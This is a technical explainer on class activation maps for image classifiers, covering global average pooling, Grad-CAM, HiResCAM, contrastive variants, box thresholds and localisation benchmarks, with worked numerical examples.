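# Class activation maps: how image classifiers locate objects without being told where they are

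## Image classifiers, feature maps and labels that do not say where

Class activation mapping finds the regions of an image that raise a neural network's score for a chosen class. It works on convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, and produces a coarse heat map that a viewer can lay over the image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique and named the maps.

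In one photograph, the class activation map for "brushing teeth" peaks on the toothbrush, and in another, the map for "cutting trees" peaks on the chainsaw. Training supplied no coordinates for either tool. The network had learned its features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier on top, using action labels that each applied to a whole photograph.

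### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides a small filter across that grid. The filter is a block of numbers too, called weights, and it may be only three pixels high and three wide. At every position the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, a step known as a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the whole operation in one line:

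$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^{T} x_{i,j},\ 0)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the patch of input centred on position $(i,j)$, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, and $f_{i,j,k}$ is the response. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the response is 0. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the response is 3, so the filter detects this kind of vertical edge. In a real network, training sets the weights.

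The responses of one filter across the image form a grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters, also called channels or units, and each produces one feature map. Each value in the map depends only on the patch beneath it, and the filter applies the same weights everywhere, so if the toothbrush moves to the right of the photograph, the responses to it move to the right of the map. Later layers repeat the operation on the stack of feature maps below them, so their filters can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling layers in between make the grid coarser, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, but preserve the relative positions of the responses.

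Krizhevsky and colleagues set a record on ImageNet in 2012 with a network called AlexNet. As Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Learning and Transferring Mid-Level Image Representations using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the network takes a 224 × 224 pixel image and passes it through five convolutional layers. The fifth layer's feature maps are 13 × 13, so one step on that grid corresponds to about 17 pixels in the image.

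But a value in a late feature map depends on far more than 17 pixels. The part of the input image that can affect one position in a feature map is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. One 3 × 3 filter covers three pixels across, a second such layer increases this to five, and a third to seven. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. Neighbouring positions in a deep layer therefore have large, overlapping receptive fields. A peak in a feature map marks the centre of the area that produced the response, but some of the pixels responsible may lie well away from it.

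### From feature maps to a class

AlexNet and many networks like it end in fully connected layers. After a final pooling step, the network puts the values of its last feature maps into a single list, which has 9,216 entries in AlexNet. AlexNet's first fully connected layer computes 4,096 outputs from that list, each a weighted sum of all 9,216 entries followed by a ReLU. That layer alone has about 38 million weights, more than half of the network's roughly 60 million. A pattern's location can still influence the outputs, but the outputs no longer form a grid, and no simple rule links an output to a place in the photograph.

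The final layer produces one number for each class, the class score, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{j} \exp(S_j)}$$

With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probability of a class depends on all the scores, so it can rise because another class's score falls. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used scores instead of probabilities to generate images that represent a class. Class activation maps also break down the score rather than the probability.

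Training compares the probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights in all the layers to make the correct class more probable. The comparison doesn't use any information about where things are in the image. A network that recognised toothbrushing from bathroom tiles would therefore score as well as one that recognised it from the brush, if the tiles predicted the label equally well.

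### Global average pooling

Class activation mapping depends on global average pooling, a layer that Lin and colleagues introduced to reduce overfitting. Fully connected layers have so many weights that they tend to overfit, which means they fit accidents of the training images and then do worse on new ones. A common remedy at the time was dropout, which sets a random half of the values entering a layer to zero during training. Lin and colleagues instead removed the fully connected layers. The last convolutional stage of their network produces one feature map for each class. Global average pooling takes the mean of each map over all positions, and the network feeds these means straight into softmax. The pooling layer has no weights to train, so it cannot overfit.

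They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Their network misclassified 11.59% of the test images with a fully connected layer at the top, 10.88% with dropout added, and 10.41% with global average pooling instead. In a more conventional convolutional network, global average pooling reduced the error from 17.56% to 16.46%, but dropout reduced it further, to 15.99%. They suggested that ordinary linear filters might be too weak to produce a usable map for each class. Their own design replaced each filter with a small neural network that slides over the image.

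The mean of a map contains no information about position, because the 169 values of a 13 × 13 map have the same mean in any order. But the map itself keeps the positions, and only simple arithmetic now separates it from the class score. Lin and colleagues looked at these maps and found that in the map for the correct class, the strongest responses fell roughly on the object, especially for objects with a clear structure, such as cars. They pointed out that the network had learned from category labels alone, and they suggested object detection as a next step. They did not measure how well the maps located objects.

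### Labels, boxes and the ImageNet measures

Measuring that requires a second kind of annotation. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes image-level labels, which record whether a class of object is present in an image, from object-level annotation, which adds a tight rectangle, called a bounding box, around each instance. Four numbers specify a bounding box.

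Boxes cost more to collect than labels and require more judgement. An annotator must decide whether to box the dog's head or the whole dog, and what to do if a sofa hides half of it. Researchers developed weakly supervised object localisation to avoid this work. It finds an object's position using a model trained only on image-level labels. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) traces the first attempts to around 2002. It also describes an inherent difficulty, which is that an image-level label does not specify whether the class name refers to a distinctive part, the whole object, or the object together with its usual surroundings.

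The standard measure of agreement between a predicted box and a true one is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area shared by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by the two together}}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, their IoU is only 1/3. A box usually passes if its IoU is at least 0.5, which equal boxes reach only if the shift is no more than a third of the width. A box around part of an object can also fail, even if it fits that part perfectly. For example, if a box fits a dog's head perfectly and the head takes up a fifth of the box around the whole dog, the IoU is 0.2.

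The ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010, used this rule in a localisation task from 2011. Its organisers wanted to test whether algorithms had learned the appearance of the object itself "rather than its image context". They dropped categories that annotators could not sensibly draw a box around, such as "New Zealand beach". Each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000, and in the validation and test images annotators have boxed every instance of that class.

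An algorithm may make five guesses for each photograph, each consisting of a class and a box. The photograph counts as correct if at least one guess names the right class and its box has an IoU above 0.5 with a true box for that class. The top-5 localisation error is the percentage of photographs for which no guess meets both conditions, and the top-1 error considers only the first guess. Both errors also depend on classification, because a guess with the wrong class fails however accurate its box is. An algorithm's localisation error can therefore never be lower than its classification error on the same guesses.

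### Locating objects before 2015

Several groups had already extracted positions from networks that had learned to classify whole images. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, which shows how strongly a small change in that pixel would change the score. To turn the result into boxes for the 2013 ImageNet challenge, they added a colour-based segmentation step, because they expected the gradient map to pick out only the most distinctive part of an object. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of an image to learn which ones the classification depended on. Bazzani, Bergamo and colleagues used the same principle to locate objects in *Self-Taught Object Localization with Deep Networks* (2014). They filled rectangles with the average colour of the training images, recorded how far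 the class score dropped, and merged neighbouring regions that caused similar drops. In their 2014 paper, Oquab and colleagues ran a network on about 500 overlapping patches of each image and drew the scores as a map, but they had used bounding boxes to label the patches for training. In *Is object localization for free?* (2015), Oquab, Bottou and colleagues trained a network without boxes. It scored every position and passed on only the highest score for each class, an operation called global max pooling. The network predicted an object's approximate position but not its extent.

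Zhou and colleagues credited global average pooling to Lin and colleagues. They claimed as their own the observation that a network with this layer can accurately locate the regions that distinguish one class from another. Their network averaged 1,024 feature maps, where Lin and colleagues had one for each class, and they placed a single layer of learned weights between the averages and the class scores. Combining the feature maps using those weights produces a map for any chosen class. Zhou and colleagues also stressed that this takes a single forward pass, whereas masking and patch scoring require many. The reduction in computation is smaller when compared with the gradient method, which needs only one backward pass. Two other claims were more important. They argued that averaging encourages a network to respond to the full extent of an object, whereas taking the maximum rewards a response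 to a single spot. They also reported that the maps remained informative on tasks for which the network's features had never been trained, as with the toothbrush.

### Three questions about a map

The toothbrush example is not enough to show that the method works, because "works" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. Whether the map falls on the object can be measured with bounding boxes and IoU. A good score can still mislead, since ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, and a map that always favoured the centre would often be right.

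When the map falls on the object, the reason lies in the network's training and architecture. Finding that reason requires an argument about what training on image labels rewards, and experiments that change one part of the network while keeping the rest fixed, because a high benchmark score cannot explain why the map falls there.

A map's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the classifier's output depended on. A map can be faithful without accurately locating the object, and the reverse is also possible. Oquab and colleagues found that their network was good at telling when a photograph contained a baseball bat or glove but poor at locating it, and they inferred that it relied mainly on context, such as the baseball field. For such a classifier, a map that highlighted the field would be faithful but fail the box test, whereas one that highlighted the bat would pass but mislead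 readers about how the network reached its answer.

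## How a class score divides into a map of locations

A class activation map rearranges the sum that produces a class score. In a network that ends in global average pooling and a single layer of weights, each position on the last feature grid adds some amount to each class's score, and the map shows those amounts. This holds regardless of what the network has learned.

### Exchanging two sums

Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions on the grid. Global average pooling reduces the feature map to its mean:

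$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

The final layer has a weight $w_k^c$ for every combination of a feature map $k$ and a class $c$. It multiplies each mean by its weight and adds up the products. Most networks also add a constant for each class, the bias $b_c$:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k + b_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) \right) + b_c$$

The order of two sums does not affect the total. The same score therefore results from adding up the weighted feature maps at each position first, and averaging over positions afterwards:

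$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) + b_c, \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map for class $c$, and its mean over all positions, plus the bias, is the class score. The bias isn't tied to any location, so a class with a large bias could score high on an image even if its map was low everywhere. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by setting the bias to zero, which they said had little or no effect on classification.

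"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" writes the pooling step as a sum, without dividing by the number of grid positions, $Z$. On a 14 × 14 grid, $Z$ is 196, so the sum is 196 times the mean, and weights 196 times smaller would give the same scores. For any fixed grid size, the map has the same shape either way.

The score splits into one term per position because every step from the feature maps to the score is linear. This would no longer hold if the network applied a ReLU to the pooled values and then passed them through another fully connected layer. Grad-CAM extends the method to networks of that kind by taking its weights from gradients.

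*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) interprets the same equation as a classifier of patches. If the network applies the final layer's weights at every position before pooling, it scores each patch of the image separately, and the score for the whole image is the average of the patch scores. Training compares only this average with the label, so the label does not determine whether a high average should come from a few high patch scores or many lower ones.

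### A worked example with four positions

Suppose that the last convolutional layer has only two units and a 2 × 2 grid. The first unit responds to a dog's muzzle, which is at the top left of the photograph. The second responds to fur, which it finds at the top right and bottom left:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

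Both feature maps have a mean of 1. Let the weights for "dog" be 1 on the muzzle unit and 0.5 on the fur unit, and let the weights for "cat" be −0.5 on the muzzle unit and 1 on the fur unit. With no bias, the dog score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the cat score is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.73 for dog and 0.27 for cat.

To obtain the maps, apply the same weights to the feature maps before averaging:

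$$M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each map gives its class score, which is 6/4 = 1.5 for dog and 2/4 = 0.5 for cat. Each cell contributes a quarter of its value, so the muzzle cell accounts for 1 of the dog score's 1.5 points and each fur cell for 0.25.

The cat map is negative at the top left because the muzzle unit has a negative weight for "cat". Feature maps that have passed through a ReLU contain no negative values, so any negative value in a class map comes from a negative weight. The zero at the bottom right means that neither unit responded there. Part of the dog could still be there, so a zero does not show that the area is background.

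Both maps combine the same two feature maps and differ only in their weights. Zhou and colleagues showed this by drawing the maps of the five highest-scoring classes for a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part, and the map for "palace" on the flat part below.

### From a map to a box

A localisation benchmark requires a rectangle, so the map needs a cutoff for which values count as part of the object. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the area where the value was more than 20% of the map's maximum, and drew the smallest box around the largest connected region of that area.

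The maximum of the dog map is 4, so a 20% threshold is 0.8. Three cells exceed it. They share edges and so form one region, and the box around them covers the whole grid. A 30% threshold is 1.2, which only the muzzle cell exceeds, so the box shrinks to a quarter of the grid. The two boxes have an IoU of only 0.25, although they come from the same map.

Enlarging the map before drawing the boxes changes them again, even though it adds no information from the network. Suppose the photograph is 224 pixels wide and linear interpolation fills in the values between the centres of neighbouring cells. Along the top row, the map then falls gradually from 4 to 1 and does not drop below the 30% threshold of 1.2 until about 160 pixels from the left edge. The 30% box is now about 160 pixels wide and 160 high, which is half the area of the photograph instead of a quarter.

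Maps from different photographs have very different maxima, so researchers rescale each map before they apply a common threshold. Dividing by the maximum is one method. Another, min-max normalisation, first shifts the map so that its lowest value becomes 0. For the dog map, whose lowest value is already 0, the two agree. For the cat map, they give:

$$\text{max: } \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{min-max: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

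Min-max normalisation gives the bottom-right cell, where neither unit responded, half the maximum value, because the strongly negative cell raises all the others. That is well above a 20% threshold. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found such low values in many real maps, and concluded that dividing by the maximum made it easier to use one threshold for all images. It is easy to overlook which normalisation a published method uses. Choe and colleagues compared papers with their released code and found a mismatch for CutMix, a training method that pastes patches of one image into another. The paper described dividing by the maximum, but the code used min-max normalisation.

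The box also depends on how "connected" is defined. In the cat map, after division by the maximum, two cells pass the threshold, and they touch only at a corner. If corners count as contact, the cells form one region and the box covers the whole grid. Otherwise they are two regions of equal size, and the box covers one cell. Because only the largest region is kept, a photograph of two dogs well apart gets a box around just one of them.

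For their entry on the ImageNet test photographs, Zhou and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a rule that used all five permitted guesses. They drew a tight box and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and a loose box for the third, because this had improved results on the validation photographs.

None of these steps is part of the computation that training optimises. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) argued in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that this makes the values in a finished map hard to interpret. In the dog map, a value of 25% of the maximum does not mean there is a 25% chance that the cell contains part of a dog. They proposed a different model, in which the location of the evidence is a variable that the network learns to estimate during training.

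### What softmax leaves undetermined

The values are ambiguous even before any rescaling. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) show that adding the same number to every class's weight on one feature map changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same for any image. But every class map changes wherever that feature map is active.

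The table applies this to the worked example. Each grid is written row by row, with a slash between the rows.

| Weights | Dog map | Cat map | Dog map minus cat map | Scores (dog, cat) | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 4, 1 / 1, 0 | −2, 2 / 2, 0 | 6, −1 / −1, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Add 1 to both fur weights | 4, 3 / 3, 0 | −2, 4 / 4, 0 | 6, −1 / −1, 0 | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.73 |
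| Subtract 2 from all four weights | −4, −3 / −3, 0 | −10, −2 / −2, 0 | 6, −1 / −1, 0 | −2.5, −3.5 | 0.73 |

In the second row, the fur cells rise from a quarter of the dog map's maximum to three quarters, so a 30% threshold keeps three cells instead of one. The muzzle cell's share of the dog score falls from two thirds to 40%, yet the classifier makes the same predictions. In the third row, the highest value in the dog map is the 0 in the empty corner, so a display that shows only positive values would be blank. Oh and Noh call this effect sign collapse, because features that counted in favour of a class now appear to count against it.

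The difference between the maps is the same in all three rows. Its mean is 1, which is the difference between the two scores, and with two classes this number alone determines the probability:

$$P_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(S_{\text{dog}} - S_{\text{cat}})\right)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) prove that, for any number of classes, adding the same grid of values to every class map leaves the probabilities unchanged. The differences between maps also stay the same, and they are enough to calculate the probabilities. Setpal and Liu state their results for HiResCAM, a related method whose maps are the same as CAM's up to a constant factor in networks of this type. They recommend using the differences, which they call ContrastiveCAMs, as the explanation.

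The prediction for a single image fixes only the mean of the difference map, and many different maps have the same mean. Keeping the feature maps and the predictions fixed on all images determines the difference map, provided that the pooled features vary independently enough from one image to the next. The final weights can then change only by a shift common to all classes.

The fur cells are positive in the original dog map, so a viewer would take the fur as evidence for a dog. They are negative in the difference map because fur raises the dog score by less than it raises the cat score, which makes "dog" less probable in this classifier. The ordinary map correctly shows the fur's contribution to the dog score, but it would mislead a viewer who wants to know why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

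*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the argument in general terms. Adding any function of the image equally to all the class scores does not change the training loss, so a single score has no definite meaning on its own.

In practice, training restricts this freedom somewhat. For one image, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the weight $w_k^c$ is $(P_c - y_c)F_k$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $P_c$ and the $y_c$ each add up to 1, so these slopes add up to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average weight on each feature map, taken across the classes, where it started. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls that average towards zero. Once it reaches zero, the average of all the class maps is zero at every position, so an ordinary class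 activation map already shows the difference between one class and the average of all of them.

To fix this, Oh and Noh stopped using softmax for the maps. They left the trained network as it was and added a copy of its final layer, which they trained to give each class a separate yes-or-no probability through a sigmoid function. Adding a constant to every score now changes the outputs, so the shared shift is no longer arbitrary. They also discarded all negative weights before drawing the map. When the correct class was given, the share of ImageNet photographs with a correct CAM box rose from 60.8% to 62.7% for the network ResNet-50, from 57.7% to 60.1% for InceptionV3, and from 59.54% to 59.57% for VGG-16. These gains are small, and some may come from discarding negative weights, so the ambiguity probably does limited damage to boxes in networks trained in the standard way. The effects were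 larger but less consistent in their tests of how well the highlighted area preserved the classifier's confidence. With CAM on ResNet-50, the average loss of confidence on bird photographs fell from 44% to 14%, but on VGG-16 the loss for photographs of cars rose from 31% to 44%.

### Comparing a class with its closest alternatives

Comparing a class with the average class does little to distinguish it from a very similar one. Most of the thousand ImageNet categories are nothing like a terrier, so a map that separates "terrier" from the average may cover everything terriers share with poodles.

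Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how often maps for different classes overlap. For photographs that a network had classified correctly, they compared the strongest 5% of pixels in the maps for its two most probable classes. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, they found no evidence that the typical overlap was below half. On DenseNet-201, the result depended on the layer. Maps from the last convolutional layer differed clearly between the two classes, but maps from the normalisation layer just before pooling did not. Overlap can be legitimate, since a network may distinguish two breeds by different details of the same head. But a viewer cannot tell from two nearly identical maps why the network chose one class over the other.

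Finer-CAM deals with this by changing what the map explains. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, illustrate the problem with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in the colour of their wings. In a photograph of a grosbeak, the blue body raises the scores of both species, and the ordinary maps for the two are nearly the same. Finer-CAM instead maps the difference between the scores. For a class $c$ and a similar class $d$, it replaces each weight with

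$$w_k^{c} - \gamma\, w_k^{d}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At $\gamma = 0$ the result is the ordinary map, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the full difference. No photograph of the other species is needed, because the classifier's weights already describe it. By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average the results for the three most similar classes. In their grosbeak photograph, the comparison moved the highlighted area from the body to the wings.

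In the worked example, with the cat as the only alternative, $\gamma = 0.6$ gives weights of 1.3 on the muzzle and −0.1 on the fur:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A final ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the muzzle remains. The subtraction has to come before the ReLU, because the ReLU would otherwise change the cat map's −2 at the muzzle to 0 and remove the evidence against "cat".

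At its default strength, $\gamma = 0.6$, Finer-CAM reduces the softmax ambiguity but does not remove it, because the comparison cancels only 60% of any shared shift. If we add 1 to both fur weights, the same formula gives 1.3 and 0.3, and the fur cells become positive again, at 0.6. Only $\gamma = 1$ cancels the shift completely, and the map is then Setpal and Liu's difference map.

To test Finer-CAM, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels that a map marked most strongly, then measured how much more the classifier's confidence fell for the correct class than for the most similar class. On photographs of 525 bird species, the gap was 0.174 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.192 with Finer-CAM added. Finer-CAM also raised the share of the map's activation inside the object's bounding box from 0.58 to 0.63 on a second set of 200 bird species, but only from 0.561 to 0.565 on cars. An older measure,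 which tracks only the confidence in the correct class as pixels are removed, showed almost no difference. The newer measure is somewhat biased towards Finer-CAM, because it is based on the same contrast between classes that Finer-CAM computes.

The benefit also depends on which alternative class is used. When Zhang and colleagues used only the second most probable class, the gap on the larger bird set was 0.198. With the fourth most probable class it was 0.174, no better than without any comparison. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, identifies the choice of alternative class as the main problem that Finer-CAM leaves open.

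Williamson and colleagues proposed another contrast, also called CASE. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. With this change, the overlap between the top two classes was significantly below half on all four networks. Unlike subtracting the other class's weights, however, this method does not cancel a shift shared by both classes. In the worked example, the original dog and cat weights have no direction in common, so CASE returns the ordinary dog map, with the fur cells at 25% of the maximum. Adding 1 to both fur weights lowers the fur cells to 12.5%, and a 20% threshold then keeps one cell instead of three.

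### Grid positions and pixels

The values of $M_c$ on the last feature grid average exactly to the class score minus the bias. This exact decomposition does not extend to the pixels of the photograph.

Part of the gap comes from low resolution. For the usual 224 × 224 pixel input, the last grid is typically 7 × 7 or 14 × 14, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026). Each value on a 7 × 7 grid covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and the smooth edges in published heat maps come from interpolation. Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 × 56, but their units respond to edges and textures, so maps from those layers tend to be noisy and less specific to a class. The class score also isn't a weighted sum of the earlier feature maps, because layers with ReLUs lie between them and the score.

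A finer grid would not close the gap entirely, because each cell's receptive field extends far beyond the square it colours in the enlarged map. The response in the muzzle cell may depend partly on the dog's ears or the carpet. Setpal and Liu infer that a region has no influence on the prediction if the difference maps are zero there. That holds for a position on the feature grid, but the pixels beneath it can still affect the score through neighbouring positions whose receptive fields include them.

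For the same reason, we can't use the muzzle cell's contribution of 1 point to predict how the dog score would change if someone painted over the top-left quarter of the photograph. The paint could alter the feature maps at all four positions, so the score might fall by more or less than 1. Finding out requires running the network again on the altered image.

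## Maps for networks without global average pooling

A class activation map needs one weight for each pair of feature map and class. A network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer has these weights, but many networks end differently. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers, separated by ReLUs, follow the last feature maps. Each feature map therefore affects a class score through thousands of paths, so no single weight describes its effect.

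To draw maps for VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers, added global average pooling and retrained the network. This made it a worse classifier, with a top-1 error on ImageNet of 33.40%, compared with 30.38% for the original, according to Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) in *Grad-CAM*. Other kinds of network, such as those that caption photographs or answer questions about them, may not allow this change.

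### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and calculates the missing weights from gradients. A forward pass produces the class score $S_c$, before softmax. A backward pass then computes the gradient of that score, its sensitivity to small changes, with respect to every value in the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Averaging the gradients over all positions gives one weight per feature map:

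$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$G_c(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\right)$$

Any differentiable output can replace the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about images for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" was strongest on the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" was strongest on the cap.

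Grad-CAM uses a ReLU to remove negative values because they were expected to mark parts of the image that belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the boxes were drawn around the area above 15% of the map's maximum, and negative values fall below that threshold with or without a ReLU. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from how the maps were rescaled, since min-max normalisation raises the values between the minimum and maximum when the minimum is negative. Using the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the mean mattered much less, giving an error of 59.96%.

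In their main comparison, which averaged over ten crops of each photograph, Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the retrained version. CAM had the lower top-5 error, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Both measures also count classification mistakes, which favours the original network. Among photographs whose top prediction was the right class, the figures imply that Grad-CAM's box was correct for about 62% and CAM's for about 64%. Grad-CAM's small top-1 lead therefore comes from the original network's better classification.

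### Where Grad-CAM and CAM agree

With global average pooling and one linear layer, each value $f_k(x,y)$ enters the class score once, multiplied by $w_k^c/Z$. Its gradient is therefore the same at every position:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The average of $Z$ equal numbers is that number, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$, and the weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z} M_c(x,y)$$

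This is the class activation map divided by the number of positions. Dividing each map by its maximum removes the constant, and the only remaining difference is the ReLU. For the dog and cat of the four-position example, Grad-CAM gives

$$G_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first is the dog map divided by four, and the second is the cat map divided by four with its negative muzzle cell set to zero.

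ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end with global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. A Grad-CAM map computed from the feature maps that enter the pooling layer is therefore an ordinary class activation map with its negative values set to zero.

### HiResCAM and the cost of averaging

The averaging step loses information when the gradient differs between positions. This happens, for example, in a network that flattens its last feature maps into a single list and connects the list directly to the class scores. The network then has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, so a pattern can count in favour of a class in one place and against it in another.

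Suppose a feature map has two positions, with responses of 3 and 1 and weights of −1 and 3 for some class. The first position contributes −3 to the class score and the second contributes 3. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1, so it returns the map (3, 1). A viewer would conclude that the first position was the main evidence for the class, although it lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and removed the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position, then adds up the feature maps:

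$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y)$$

In the example, this gives (−3, 3), or (0, 3) if a ReLU follows. The proof that HiResCAM is correct for all networks of this kind is short. With one fully connected layer, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c$$

The gradient with respect to $f_k(x,y)$ is the weight $w_k^c(x,y)$, so the inner sum is $H_c(x,y)$. The HiResCAM values therefore add up to the class score minus the bias, and each value is exactly what its position contributed. Global average pooling is the special case in which the weight is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, and there HiResCAM also equals the class activation map divided by $Z$. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are thus two extensions of CAM that agree on the networks CAM was designed for but can disagree on all others.

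Neither method has a guarantee when several layers with ReLUs follow the feature maps, because the gradient then describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a hidden unit computes $h = \max(0,\ 1 - f)$ from a response $f$, and the class score is $1 - h$. When $f$ is 3, the hidden unit is off, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, which researchers call saturation. Both methods then give a blank map, even though the score would fall to 0 if the response disappeared.

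The table shows what each method guarantees. "Exact" means that the values before any ReLU account for the whole class score apart from the bias.

| What follows the feature maps | CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| One fully connected layer with a weight for each position | Unavailable | Can highlight positions that lower the score | Exact |
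| Several layers with ReLUs between them | Unavailable | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The last row also applies to any network whose maps come from an earlier convolutional layer. When an explanation must be trustworthy, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network from the first two rows. Even for those networks, the guarantee covers positions on the feature grid, not pixels.

### How much the two maps differ in practice

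To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. They trained both on 7,087 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes of object, using only image-level labels. On the 1,449 validation photographs, they computed the distance between each map and the true contributions of the positions (the square root of the summed squared differences). The average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. For HiResCAM it was zero in every class, as the proof guarantees. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's error occurs in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

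Grad-CAM nevertheless matched objects' outlines slightly better. With the best threshold for each method and class, its mean IoU with the hand-drawn outlines was 31.8% on the ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%, and HiResCAM did better in nine of the 20 classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the highlighted area beyond the positions the network used, and that the extra area often happens to cover more of the object.

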